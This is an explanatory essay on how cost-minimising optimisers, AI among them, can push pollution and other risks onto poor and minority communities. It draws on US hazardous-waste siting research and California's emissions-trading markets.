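# How optimising AI systems may allocate risk unequally across communities

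## How a cost-minimising objective decides who bears a risk

Optimisation means searching a set of options for the one that scores best on a stated measure. Companies and governments use it to route lorries, run power grids and decide which patients get extra care. Training a machine-learning model is also optimisation, because a computer searches for the settings that minimise the model's prediction errors. Many decisions made through optimisation expose particular people in particular places to dangers such as pollution, a power cut or a missed inspection. Environmental justice, a field of study and a protest movement, grew up around evidence that poor and minority neighbourhoods in the United States get more than their share of such dangers. The worry about AI is that software built to minimise cost could reproduce that pattern without anyone having chosen it.

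An optimiser is any procedure that does this kind of search, whether it runs on a computer or is carried out by a committee with a spreadsheet. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, break the problem it solves into three parts. The decision variable is whatever the decision-maker can change, such as the site of a plant. The objective is the quantity to minimise or maximise. A constraint is a limit, such as a budget or a legal cap on emissions, that every acceptable option must meet regardless of the effect on the objective.

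Risk allocation is the division of a given chance of harm among people or places. A proxy is a measured quantity that carries information about something else, as land prices do about residents' incomes.

Minimising total cost allocates risk only as a by-product. The total is a sum of dollars that doesn't distinguish between the people who lose them, so a $3m loss to one family counts the same as a $3m loss spread over a million taxpayers. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a shirt company that looks for the cheapest textiles and ends up with a factory where conditions are dangerous. The solution determined the working conditions even though they were not part of the problem. The formula also doesn't show whether the company forgot about the workers or left them out on purpose.

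### One facility, two neighbourhoods

Suppose a company must build a facility in one of two neighbourhoods. Neighbourhood A has 1,000 residents, and land there costs $20m. Neighbourhood B is poorer and has 3,000 residents, and land there costs $5m. Over its lifetime, the facility would kill 0.1% of the people around it, which is one person in A or three in B. Each resident would face the same risk at either site, but the company's choice determines which people face it and how many.

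Who bears the risk depends on the monetary value the company assigns to a death. One old method uses the earnings the victim would have had, here $3m in A and $1m in B. Another assigns the same value to every death, here $12m.

| Price put on a death | Total cost in A | Total cost in B | Cheaper site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20m | $5m | B |
| Lost earnings | $20m + $3m = $23m | $5m + $3m = $8m | B |
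| $12m for everyone | $20m + $12m = $32m | $5m + $36m = $41m | A |

In the lost-earnings row, one death valued at $3m equals three deaths valued at $1m each, so the deaths cancel out and the land price determines the result, just as it would if the company had ignored the deaths. Someone reading the company's analysis would find a line for loss of life and might reasonably assume that it had affected the result.

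Setting an equal price per death isn't enough to protect B, either. At $3m for everyone, A costs $23m and B costs $14m. A becomes cheaper only when the common price passes $7.5m, where the two extra deaths in B outweigh the $15m saved on land. This happens because B has more people, not because it is poor. If each neighbourhood had 1,000 residents, B would be cheaper at any common price. To protect B for being poor, the company would need to add something to the objective, such as the distributional weights that some economists favour, which count a dollar lost by a poor person more heavily.

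A constraint, by contrast, could exclude B however cheap its land was, for example if the law ruled out any site with more than two expected deaths. But Laufer and colleagues point out that constraints give no reason to prefer one permitted option over another, so under a two-death cap, a site with two expected deaths is as acceptable as a site with none. They also note that the best-scoring solution tends to sit right at the limit.

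### Four channels

In the example, a cost objective pushes risk toward poorer people in the simplest way, because things the company has to buy, most obviously land, are cheaper where they live. Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins (2018), in their economics review *Environmental Justice*, add low-wage labour and access to transport, and note that a railway or expressway may run where it does because of past discrimination. This can happen without anyone at the company disliking the residents of B. At least one statistical study of real siting decisions found that such economic factors mattered more than the direct effect of local demographics.

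The price put on harm also affects who bears a risk. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), analysts in the 1960s and 1970s valued a saved life at the victim's expected earnings. The method lost favour because people do not value their family and friends mainly for what they earn. Analysts now use the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their annual chance of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death, so the value is $10m.

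The two methods give very different numbers. *Potential Damages in Heavy Truck Crashes* (Miller, 2013) gives a low estimate of about $1.27m in 2012 dollars for the economic loss from an average crash death, nearly all of it lost productivity. The official value for 2012 was $9.1m. The example's break-even price of $7.5m lies between the two, so the choice of method could determine which neighbourhood bears the risk. The $12m in the table is realistic, since the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with updates to March 2026, lists $11.8m for 2021, $12.5m for 2022 and $14.2m for 2025.

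Switching to willingness to pay still leaves the calculation dependent on income, because richer people will pay more for safety. In 2008 the Department of Transportation used an estimate that the value of a statistical life rises by about 0.55% for every 1% rise in income. It used the estimate only to update the national figure, and it applies a single value to everybody within any one year. That is a policy decision, and another analyst could choose to vary the value by income. If a death in A is still valued at $12m and the value falls with income at the department's rate, a death in B, where people earn a third as much, is valued at about $6.6m. A then costs $32m and B about $25m, so the facility goes back to B. Measuring harm by lost property value also lowers the cost counted in B, since the same percentage fall takes fewer dollars off a cheap house.

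Often the operator pays nothing for the harm, so the objective counts it as zero. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the transaction an externality. Banzhaf and colleagues describe a polluter with no private cost for its emissions, which keeps emitting until one more unit would bring it no benefit. Leaving out the harm hurts the poor because the objective then has nothing to weigh against the cheap land where they live, though the omission is not in itself biased against them.

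Flint, Michigan, is a real case that did not involve AI. In April 2014, under a manager who answered to the state treasury and not to residents, the city changed its water source to save money. It did not use the corrosion controls required for large water systems. Researchers later found elevated lead in the water and in young children's blood. The city switched back 17 months after the original change. Flint's median income was about half the state's and most of its residents were Black, so the effects of poverty and race cannot be separated in this case.

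An administrative decision can also remove a harm from the total being minimised. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency said its earlier estimates had given "a false sense of precision", in a passage quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026). Good Morning America reported that the agency will go on quantifying the emissions and says it will still consider lives saved. Economists have objected, including in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. In a total made up of dollars, a benefit left out because its value is uncertain counts the same as a benefit of zero.

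The remaining channel is resistance, which costs a company money through lawsuits, delays and compensation. A company that expects less resistance in one place will count that place as cheaper. In the table's last row, A was $9m cheaper than B. If the company expects a $10m legal fight in A and none in B, A's cost rises to $42m and B becomes the cheaper site at $41m. In 1984 the consultants Cerrell Associates wrote a report for a California state agency on which communities would not protest against a waste site. The traits that Banzhaf and colleagues quote from it are low income, no college education, Catholicism and little involvement in voluntary associations, but not race.

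Some of this has a serious economic defence. If residents have the right to refuse a facility and choose to accept it in return for jobs or cash, both sides gain, and any injustice lies in the distribution of income that made the offer attractive. Banzhaf and colleagues take this argument seriously, but say it needs residents with full information and full power to bargain, which they call "admittedly big 'ifs'". A community that a company picked because it was unlikely to object probably has neither.

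### The World Bank memo

*The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers, 1991) states the lost-earnings logic starkly. The World Bank memo, dated 12 December 1991 and signed by Lawrence Summers, then the bank's chief economist, asked whether the bank should be encouraging dirty industries to move to poor countries. Its first reason was that the cost of unhealthy pollution depends on the earnings people lose through illness and death, so the pollution belongs where wages are lowest. The memo called this logic "impeccable". The middle row of the table applies the same logic to neighbourhoods instead of countries.

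The passage may not have been meant seriously. After it leaked in early 1992, Summers told The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, that he had written it ironically and did not favour valuing a life by earnings. In Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001), Lant Pritchett, a young economist on Summers's staff, said that he had written it himself, as an "ironic aside" in a seven-page critique of a draft report, and that someone had doctored the memo to make the aside look like a policy proposal. Pritchett doubts that Summers read that part before signing. The two accounts differ on who wrote the passage, though Pritchett also says that Summers insisted on taking responsibility for anything he signed.

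The memo's irony matters less than it might seem, because its conclusion does follow from its premise. Software that minimised lost earnings would make the same recommendation in earnest. Dropping lost earnings wouldn't defeat the argument, because another of the memo's reasons was based on willingness to pay, namely that demand for a clean environment rises steeply with income.

### Why deleting the income column changes nothing

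Taking income out of the data does not change the outcome in the example. Without separate earnings figures, the company could price every death at the average across both neighbourhoods, $1.5m, which gives $21.5m for A and $9.5m for B. Or it could leave the deaths out, which gives $20m for A and $5m for B. B is cheaper in both cases because the calculation still includes the land price, which is a proxy for income.

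Deleting the land price as well is hardly an option, because the company really does have to pay for the land. This makes siting harder than the textbook case of a proxy, in which a lender, say, uses a postcode that it could manage without. The proxy here is a true cost, and a more accurate model of costs would only track it more closely. A remedy has to change what the objective counts or add a constraint. (Income can also get in through the outcome that a model learns to predict, as it did in a health-care score that used cost to stand for need.)

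### Harm to people outside the system

Software can also harm people who have never used it. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018), in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, argue that fairness researchers tend to miss this because they mostly ask whether an algorithm treats its own users equally. One of their examples is Waze, a navigation app that sends drivers through side streets when the main road is slow. The app could work as intended and give every driver an equally good route, but still fill a residential street with cars. Residents who don't use it have no explicit way to send it feedback.

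Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, express the idea mathematically, using B for the benefit of a system to everyone it affects. Even a well-meaning provider has only its own model of B, which may cover only users. The externality is the true benefit under the settings the provider picks using its model, minus the true benefit under the settings it would have picked using B. If the result is negative, people are worse off than they needed to be. For a certain class of benefit functions, and for small errors, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the provider's model, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss.

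They also simulated Leonia, New Jersey, a town beside a bridge into New York City. Waze had sent so much traffic through Leonia that the town briefly, and illegally, closed its streets to non-residents. In the simulation, Waze starts routing cars through town once the highway slows to about 31 miles per hour. By making selected streets up to 75% slower, the town could delay this until the highway slowed to 19 miles per hour, but its own residents' trips would also take longer. The model doesn't include incomes, so Leonia is an example of harm to bystanders, not of harm to the poor.

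*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) proposes adding such effects to the objective, which becomes the original cost, plus a weight times the harm to outsiders, minus another weight times any benefit to them. With both weights at zero, the siting problem reverts to the first row of the table. Choosing the weights is the hard part, and a weight that rose with income would bring back the lost-earnings problem.

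### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether this happens with AI comes in four kinds, which deserve different amounts of trust. Some systems, such as the health-care score, have been in real use, so researchers can check how they affected people. Simulations, which supply much of what is known about shifting computing between data centres, show what an optimiser would do with a given objective, but not that any operator has used it. Hazardous-waste siting and emissions trading are cost-minimising processes in which the search for lower costs was carried out by firms and markets rather than AI. Laws and official rules set out what a decision-maker must count or may not do, but they are not evidence of what happens in practice.

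There is little direct evidence that an AI system has moved a physical hazard toward a poor community. Much of the argument relies on analogy with the older processes, and some of the best-known studies of those processes measured race rather than poverty.

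## Hazardous waste sites in the United States

Companies and state agencies were choosing hazardous waste sites long before software could have done it for them, and none of the decisions in this case involved AI. But cost and availability weighed heavily in those decisions. Researchers have spent decades counting who lives near the sites, and their results conflict more than is commonly assumed, especially on whether the pattern follows income or race.

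### Warren County

In 1978 illegal dumping on behalf of a transformer company left PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along more than 200 miles of North Carolina roads. *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983), a report by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, describes how the state looked for a site where it could bury the contaminated soil, as it needed to do. The state considered more than 90 locations. It wanted at least 16 acres with road access, away from dense population and close to the spills, and federal rules added requirements for soil, slope and groundwater. Eleven sites looked likely to qualify, but underground tests eliminated nine of them.

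That left two sites, one in Chatham County and one in Warren County, which the state rated as essentially equivalent. Chatham's county government owned its site and refused to sell, so the state took the one in Warren. In 1980 Warren County was 59.5% Black, and 24.9% of its families were below the poverty line. The figures for Chatham were 26.9% and 6.4%.

The criteria that GAO lists include neither race nor income. They worked as constraints, and once they had cut the list to two, the result depended on which owner would sell. Banzhaf and colleagues are harsher about the outcome than GAO. They describe the Warren site as scientifically unsuitable, because the water table was shallow and neighbours relied on private wells. They also point out that Chatham residents had a say because their site was public land, while the Warren site was a foreclosed private property. (The state did hold a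 hearing in Warren, but only after picking it.)

Protests in 1982 ended in more than 500 arrests, according to the United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice's *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987). The protests drew national attention but did not stop the landfill. In 1993 evidence emerged that it was leaking, and the eventual clean-up cost $18m.

### The first counts

The sociologist Robert Bullard mapped Houston's waste sites as evidence for a lawsuit over a landfill. He reported in 1983 that all five landfills and six of the eight incinerators that the city owned were in Black neighbourhoods, although only about a quarter of Houston's residents were Black. These sites took ordinary rubbish rather than hazardous waste, and Bullard compared them by race, not income.

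The protests in Warren County led two members of Congress to request GAO's 1983 study. It covered eight southeastern states, where GAO found four hazardous waste landfills that were not attached to a factory. GAO used 1980 census data to describe the small area around each landfill.

| Landfill | Black share, host area | Black share, state | Poverty, host area | Poverty, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
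| Chemical Waste Management, Alabama | 90% | 26% | 42% | 19% |
| SCA Services, South Carolina | 38% | 30% | 31% | 16% |
| Industrial Chemical, South Carolina | 52% | 30% | 26% | 16% |
| Warren County, North Carolina | 66% | 22% | 32% | 14% |

Every host area had a larger Black share of its population and more poverty than its state, so these four sites can't show whether siting was related to race, poverty or both. Each area also had fewer than 900 residents, so it might be better to compare them with other sparsely populated places, but GAO didn't do this. It also didn't examine why the sites were chosen, who lived there when they opened, or whether they endangered anyone.

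The United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice compared ZIP code areas nationwide that had commercial hazardous waste facilities, which take other people's waste for a fee, with areas that had none. The average minority share of the population was 12% in areas with no facility, 24% in areas with one, and 38% in areas that had either two or more facilities or one of the country's five largest landfills. Host communities also had lower incomes and house values, but race was a stronger predictor of where facilities were located, even after controls for region and urbanisation.

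The commission also counted closed and abandoned toxic sites and reported that three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in a community with at least one. More than half of the US population did as well, so this finding is weaker than it sounds.

Twenty years later, Bullard, Mohai and colleagues (2008) updated the study in *Toxic Wastes And Race At Twenty*. Using the 2000 census, they found that racial and socioeconomic gaps persisted. More than half of the people within 3 km of a facility were people of colour, according to The University Record's *Minority, low-income neighborhoods targeted for hazardous waste*. In greater Los Angeles, people of colour made up 91% of the 1.2 million people living less than two miles away, according to KFF Health News' *California Has Nation’s Highest Percentage of Minorities Living Near Toxic, Hazardous Waste*. The team reported that people of colour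 were more concentrated around the sites than earlier work had shown, but this doesn't mean the problem had grown since 1987, because the counting method had also changed.

Municipal landfills may differ from hazardous waste sites. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995) examined a national sample of municipal landfills that took no hazardous waste. At fewer than half of them, minority or low-income people made up a larger share of the population within a mile than in the rest of the county. GAO also reviewed ten earlier studies of waste facilities, whose findings conflicted. According to GAO's *10 Studies on Demographics Near Waste Facilities*, none of them had followed a neighbourhood over time or measured how much harmful material reached the residents.

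### Counting by tract and counting by distance

In 1994 Douglas Anderton and colleagues challenged the claim that race predicted where hazardous waste facilities were located. They compared census tracts, small areas that the Census Bureau draws to hold similar numbers of people. After controlling for socioeconomic differences, they found no significant link between a tract's racial makeup and the presence of a facility. The host tracts stood out for how many of their residents worked in manufacturing.

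The environmental researchers Paul Mohai and Robin Saha blame the method for results like this. A made-up city of 11 tracts, each with 4,000 residents, shows the problem. A hazardous waste facility stands in the corner of a large tract, next to two small, crowded tracts where most residents belong to minorities.

| Tracts | Residents | Minority share | Area within 3 km of the facility |
|---|---|---|---|
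| Host tract | 4,000 | 20% | One tenth |
| Two tracts next door | 8,000 | 60% | All |
| Eight other tracts | 32,000 | 10% | None |

Comparing tracts shows no disparity, because the host tract is 20% minority and so are the other ten combined. But a 3 km circle around the facility takes in all 8,000 people next door, plus about 400 from the host tract if its residents are evenly spread. Of those 8,400 people, 4,880 (58%) belong to minorities, compared with 11% of the people outside the circle. The tract comparison missed this difference because it counted most of the people living near the facility as living away from it.

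The circle does not bias the result towards a disparity. If the two crowded tracts had been entirely white, it would have given a minority share of about 1%.

Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, report that 71% of hazardous waste facilities stand within half a mile of their census tract's boundary, and that host tracts range from 0.07 to 7,521 square miles. When they analysed the same facilities by host tract and by distance in 2006, race was not significant by tract, but Black and Hispanic shares of the population were significantly higher within one and three miles of the facilities.

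Banzhaf and colleagues similarly found that results depended on the counting method when they studied a different hazard, the toxic emissions that large polluters reported in 2000. They found no positive link between emissions and the Black or Hispanic share of the population when they counted emissions by tract, but they did find one when they counted all emissions within 3 km of a tract's centre. Both methods showed a link between emissions and lower incomes at the local level.

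The case for using distance is stronger, but distance is still a proxy for exposure. Wind and groundwater carry pollution further in some directions than in others, and equal weights of two chemicals can differ in toxicity by a factor of millions. Banzhaf and colleagues say that studies with more careful measures of exposure have found much the same correlations. They also note that tracts can mislead in the other direction, because the Census Bureau tries to group similar people together. A small minority neighbourhood beside a facility may therefore share a tract with similar neighbourhoods much further away.

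Findings also depend on the size of the geographic unit. One review of 110 environmental justice studies found that most of those reporting no correlation had used large areas. In North Carolina, big polluters are often in the richer counties but in the poorer tracts within them, so an audit by county could suggest that pollution falls on the well-off.

### Did the sites come first?

A gap measured today in how close different groups live to hazardous waste sites could have arisen in two ways. Companies may have put facilities where poor and minority residents already lived. Or the facilities may have lowered house prices, so that people who could afford to leave did, and poorer people moved in. In the second case, the original choice of site could have been neutral.

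Vicki Been, a law professor, pressed this point in 1994 by re-examining the earlier evidence. The landfills in GAO's study had been placed in areas that were already disproportionately Black, but in Houston Been found signs of both disproportionate siting and later demographic change. Been and Francis Gupta published a national study in 1997, which Mohai and Saha (2015) review in a companion article with the same main title. The Black share of a tract at the start of a decade had no significant effect on whether it received a facility during that decade. Tracts with a large Hispanic share in 1970 were somewhat more likely to receive one, but the effect was absent for 1980 and 1990. Poorer tracts were less likely to receive one. The neighbourhoods also changed little after a facility arrived, so Been and Gupta found little support for either process.

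Been and Gupta had counted people by census tract, so Mohai and Saha ran a national study using distance instead. It covered 319 commercial facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995, sorted into six five-year groups. For each group, they used the census nearest in date to compare people living within 3 km of a facility with people further away. Minorities were over-represented near the new sites in every period. When Mohai and Saha repeated the analysis by tract, the gaps shrank to almost nothing, which suggests that the difference in method explains much of their disagreement with Been and Gupta.

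The gaps also widened after the facilities opened, but the change had usually begun a decade or two earlier. White residents were already leaving, and Hispanic and Asian residents were already arriving, while the number of Black residents stayed fairly steady. Mohai and Saha conclude that changing neighbourhoods attract facilities, rather than facilities causing neighbourhoods to change, as the move-in explanation holds. A 2001 study of Los Angeles by Manuel Pastor and colleagues found the same, even where one minority was replacing another and the total minority share was stable.

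It is too early to rule out the move-in explanation. Banzhaf and colleagues explain why such moves can be hard to detect in neighbourhood averages. If a clean-up makes a poor area more attractive and the poorest residents of a richer area move there, average income rises in both places. A comparison between them may then show no effect, even though the clean-up caused people to move. Studies of individual households avoid this problem. One study followed Black and white families between 1991 and 2007 and found that, among families who moved often, white families tended to end up in successively cleaner tracts and Black families in dirtier ones, even after controlling for socioeconomic differences.

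### Race and income

Mohai and Saha also tested whether race mattered after controlling for property values, education and occupation, though not income itself. They conclude that racial disparities persisted throughout the 30 years, but their detailed results are less consistent. Tracts with a larger Black share were more likely to be near new facilities between 1976 and 1985, but less likely in the decade before that, other things being equal. The Hispanic share was a more consistent predictor, but not for 1991–95 or for 1971–75, when no racial variable was a statistically significant predictor in the expected direction.

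Property values made no significant difference before 1981 but did in all three periods from then on. For 1981–85, the estimate implies that a tract with average property values $10,000 lower had about 25% higher odds of being near a new facility. These results suggest that land prices played a role but do not explain the whole pattern.

City studies also disagree. In Denver, socioeconomic gaps around polluting plants were larger than racial ones, and controlling for socioeconomic differences mostly removed the effect of race. In Los Angeles, race was the stronger predictor. The Denver researchers compared ZIP codes and the Los Angeles researchers used distance, which may also explain some of the disagreement.

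For hazardous waste facilities, the evidence for an independent effect of race is, on balance, stronger than the evidence for an effect of poverty. For factory emissions, low income is the more dependable correlate because the correlation persists when the method changes. Banzhaf and colleagues add that the distinction between race and income matters for finding the cause of an inequality, but not for deciding whether one exists. If Black residents live with more pollution, that is an inequality even if the cause is that they are poorer.

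### Proposed causes

Cheap land is the explanation closest to pure cost minimisation. It fits the economist Ann Wolverton's siting study, mentioned earlier, in which economic factors mattered more than local demographics. Her result may differ from Mohai and Saha's because she looked at industrial polluters in general. A waste company may worry less than a factory owner about workers and supply routes, and more about whether anyone will stop it from opening.

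The timing gives some support to the idea that sites follow the path of least resistance. In Michigan, Saha and Mohai found little disparity in hazardous waste siting before 1970. A disparity appeared in the 1970s and grew in the 1980s, as people learned to fear such waste from disasters such as Love Canal, a neighbourhood built on a chemical dump in New York State. Land in poor areas was presumably cheap before 1970 too, but richer communities had not yet begun to fight the sites. Another study found that firms were more likely to expand hazardous waste processing in places with low voter turnout.

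The 1984 report by Cerrell Associates is a written example of planning around public resistance. Energy Justice Network's *Cerrell Associates' Environmental Discrimination* reproduces the report after a page of campaigners' commentary. The 1984 report dealt with plants that burn rubbish to produce energy, not hazardous waste. California had 43 of these plants in planning, and the consultants considered public opposition the most formidable obstacle.

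The proposed siting method was close to an algorithm. Engineers would first find the technically feasible sites. Planners would then rate each site by the people living around it, giving more weight to strong predictors of resistance, such as age, education and political outlook, than to weaker ones, such as low income. They would also count the homes within one, five and ten miles, giving the closest homes the most weight. Under this method, neighbourhoods of middle or higher status "should not fall at least within the one-mile and five-mile radii" of a site.

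The report has more caveats than its reputation suggests. The consultants warned that poor neighbourhoods would usually object too, and they preferred heavy industrial land with few homes nearby. They also advised cities against sending their rubbish to the countryside. *Study Finds Poor Neighborhoods Make Best Sites for Incinerators* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1988) reports that the public learned of the report only in 1987, from the Los Angeles Times. Energy Justice Network says that California eventually built three of the 43 plants, all in communities of colour. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that anyone used the consultants' ratings to pick the sites.

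In 1988 a company proposed a toxic waste incinerator near Kettleman City, California, a town that was 90% Hispanic and where 40% of residents spoke no English. Officials gave poor public notice, provided translators grudgingly and held meetings in places that were hard to reach. The county initially approved the plan. It would have collected $7m a year, which it could spend across 1,400 square miles, while the pollution would have stayed in Kettleman City.

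Zoning can produce a racial pattern in the location of waste sites even without cheap land or weak local opposition. In the early and middle twentieth century, US cities used zoning and property laws to separate the races and to put industry in or beside minority neighbourhoods. A company now looking for land zoned for industry will find much of it in the same places. Mohai and Saha call this "side-effect" discrimination, because the company need not intend it.

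A few case studies report deliberate racism by the companies themselves, but Banzhaf and colleagues regard the claim as a distraction because few activists rely on it. Mohai and Saha's preferred explanation is racial discrimination, in which they include the legacy of zoning, together with political weakness. Their statistics can't separate these causes, because a racial gap that remains after controlling for property values could come from prejudice, old zoning maps or a company's guess about who will sue.

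Housing markets would produce unequal exposure even if every site were chosen at random. Cleaner neighbourhoods cost more, so richer households outbid poorer ones for them. Discrimination by lenders and estate agents has also kept some minority families in polluted areas even when they could afford to move. If housing markets are the main cause of unequal exposure, cleaning up a site may not help nearby tenants, because their rents rise. Economists have not settled how much each mechanism contributes, and Banzhaf and colleagues call for more research on this in the published version of their review.

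### If an optimiser chose the site

Suppose a company gave an optimiser the data behind these studies, including land prices, zoning maps, census tables and records of past disputes, and told it to find the cheapest site. The site it chose would depend on which costs and limits the company included in the calculation.

An optimiser that minimised only land price would tend to place sites in poor neighbourhoods, and would expose minority residents only to the extent that they live on cheap land. Race predicted where real sites were placed between 1976 and 1990, even after Mohai and Saha controlled for property values. The optimiser might well have produced a smaller racial gap than the human decision-makers did. It might also have been worse for the poor, because Been and Gupta found that real facilities tended not to be placed in the poorest tracts.

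If a siting model included the expected cost of delays and lawsuits and was trained on past disputes, it could reproduce something like the Cerrell profile without anyone asking for it, because education, age and voter turnout may predict who opposes a site. Neighbourhoods in transition would also have low expected costs if their residents have had less time to organise. Removing race and income from the data would do little to prevent this.

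Zoning would constrain the system's choice of sites. If every permitted site is beside a minority neighbourhood, a system with a better objective can still only choose among those neighbourhoods, even if it gives heavy weight to harm to their residents. To make other sites available, the company, or more likely the city, would have to change the zoning map.

The risk of reproducing prejudice comes from label choice, the choice of outcome a model is trained to predict. A model trained to predict where companies have put facilities in the past would learn the influence of both land prices and any prejudice on those decisions. Minimising cost does not in itself reward an optimiser for reproducing prejudice, because prejudice is not part of the objective.

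The housing market would matter most if the company chose sites repeatedly. An optimiser choosing between two identical neighbourhoods where land costs $10m might pick one at random, and an audit on opening day would find nothing wrong. If the facility then lowers local land prices by a tenth, the next site costs $9m there and $10m in the other neighbourhood, so the optimiser puts the second facility beside the first. Poorer households move in as housing gets cheaper, and each new facility widens the price difference, so the optimiser keeps choosing the same neighbourhood.

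## Emissions trading in California

In the siting example, the cheapest option was in the poorer neighbourhood because land there cost less. The cost of cutting pollution isn't inherently linked to income in this way, since it depends on factors such as a plant's age and industry. Emissions trading, or cap-and-trade, is a way of making those cuts as cheaply as possible. A government limits total pollution and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit, so the market determines where the cuts happen and nobody chooses which neighbourhoods get the smallest ones. California has run two of these markets. Neither relies on AI, but both show how minimising cost affected the distribution of pollution in practice.

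### How trading finds the cheapest cuts

The marginal cost of abatement is the cost of cutting one more ton of emissions. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons a year, one upwind of a poor neighbourhood and the other upwind of a rich one. The government gives each plant 60 permits, each allowing one ton of emissions, so the plants must cut 80 tons between them. At the rich neighbourhood's plant, the first ton costs $1 to cut, the second $2, and so on. The poor neighbourhood's plant is harder to clean up, and its cuts cost $3, $6, $9 and so on.

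Without trading, each plant would cut 40 tons. The last ton would cost $120 at the poor neighbourhood's plant but only $40 at the other. If the second plant cut one more ton for $41 and sold its spare permit for $80, both owners would gain. They would keep trading until the last ton cost the same at both plants, which happens at $60, when the poor neighbourhood's plant has cut 20 tons and the other 60. This is the cheapest way to divide the 80 tons.

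| Rule | Cut upwind of the poor neighbourhood | Cut upwind of the rich neighbourhood | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts, no trading | 40 tons | 40 tons | $3,280 |
| Trading, cuts dearer at the poor neighbourhood's plant | 20 tons | 60 tons | $2,460 |
| Trading, cuts dearer at the rich neighbourhood's plant | 60 tons | 20 tons | $2,460 |

In the middle row, trading saves a quarter of the cost, but the poor neighbourhood's air is dirtier than it would be under equal cuts, because its plant emits 80 tons instead of 60. The neighbourhood is still better off than with no policy. In the last row, the two plants' costs are swapped, and the poor neighbourhood gets most of the improvement.

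*Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* (Hernandez-Cortes and Meng, 2020) uses a similar two-plant model to argue that theory can't predict which of these will happen. Researchers rarely know what cuts would cost at each plant. Older regulations also make prediction harder, because they may already have forced some plants to make more expensive cuts than others.

### The Los Angeles market

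RECLAIM, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, opened in Los Angeles in 1994 with 392 facilities. It replaced more than 40 conventional rules and mainly targeted nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. The number of permits fell by over 70% in the first ten years, but regulators had issued so many at the start that the cap did not limit emissions until about 1999.

Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011), in *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, estimated what would have happened under the old rules by comparing 212 RECLAIM facilities with similar ones that had stayed under conventional regulation because they were elsewhere in California or too small to be in the market. From a pool of 1,222 such facilities, they matched each RECLAIM facility to three in the same narrow industry that had similar emissions before 1994 and were in counties that failed the federal ozone standard.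 Between the early 1990s and 2004–05, emissions at the average RECLAIM facility fell by about 21 tons more than at its matches, or 20% of its original emissions. The size of this extra cut had no statistically significant link with neighbourhood income or the share of residents who were Black or Hispanic.

That doesn't show that everyone gained equally. Fowlie and colleagues also averaged the extra cuts over the people living within a mile of each facility, and the averages are much larger for richer and white residents. Unlike the main analysis, these averages do not control for how much each facility had emitted before.

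Grainger and Ruangmas (2017), in *Who Wins from Emissions Trading?*, objected that a circle around a facility doesn't account for wind and hills, and in Los Angeles hilltop neighbourhoods tend to be richer. They kept the same matching method but used HYSPLIT, a computer model of how air carries pollution, to work out who was downwind. They also left out power plants, which reduced the sample to 199 facilities.

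| Average extra cut in nitrogen oxides, in tons per facility | Fowlie and colleagues, within one mile | Grainger and Ruangmas, downwind, without power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income residents | 7.2 | 14.6 |
| High-income residents | 49.2 | 14.6 |
| White residents | 33.8 | 13.9 |
| Black residents | 13.5 | 19.2 |
| Hispanic residents | 8.8 | 14.4 |

The income gap disappears in the right-hand column, partly because the wind spreads each plant's emissions over a large and mixed area. But when Grainger and Ruangmas separated poverty from race, they found that poorer areas had done worse than richer areas with the same racial makeup. Each extra percentage point of poverty downwind was associated with about 14.6 more tons of nitrogen oxides from a facility, as large as the programme's average benefit. At a given poverty rate, Black residents got larger emissions cuts than white residents,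 and Hispanic residents got smaller ones. The Hispanic result was statistically significant under only one of the two methods they used to calculate uncertainty.

None of these links was significant when the analysis included the 13 power plants that had been left out. Those plants had emitted an average of 526 tons each and had cut that by 93%, so they strongly affect the results. During California's electricity crisis, the price of a permit rose from about $2,000 a ton in January 2000 to over $120,000 in March 2001. Regulators responded by taking 14 power producers out of the market and ordering them to install the best available controls. Much of the clean-up at the 13 plants may therefore have come from this order rather than from trading. Excluding them gives a better test of the market's effect, but the results that include them better reflect what residents experienced.

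Another comparison with conventional regulation is more favourable to emissions trading. Mansur and Sheriff, in *Do Pollution Markets Harm Low-Income and Minority Communities?*, ranked whole distributions of emissions instead of comparing averages. They found that trading had benefited every demographic group and had distributed pollution more equitably overall, even after they accounted for its lower total pollution. White and upper-income residents still had the more desirable distributions.

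### The carbon market

California opened a market in greenhouse gas permits in 2013. It covers facilities that emit at least 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, so it makes sense to let companies cut emissions wherever that is cheapest. But burning fuel also releases fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which harm people who live downwind. The permits do not cover these co-pollutants, so where they are emitted is a by-product of where companies find it cheapest to cut carbon.

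According to Pastor and Morello-Frosch (2024) in *Cap-and-Trade*, a presentation to a state advisory committee, everyone agrees that pollution was unequal by race and income before the market opened and that the market's side benefits would be unequal too. Researchers disagree about whether the market made the inequality worse.

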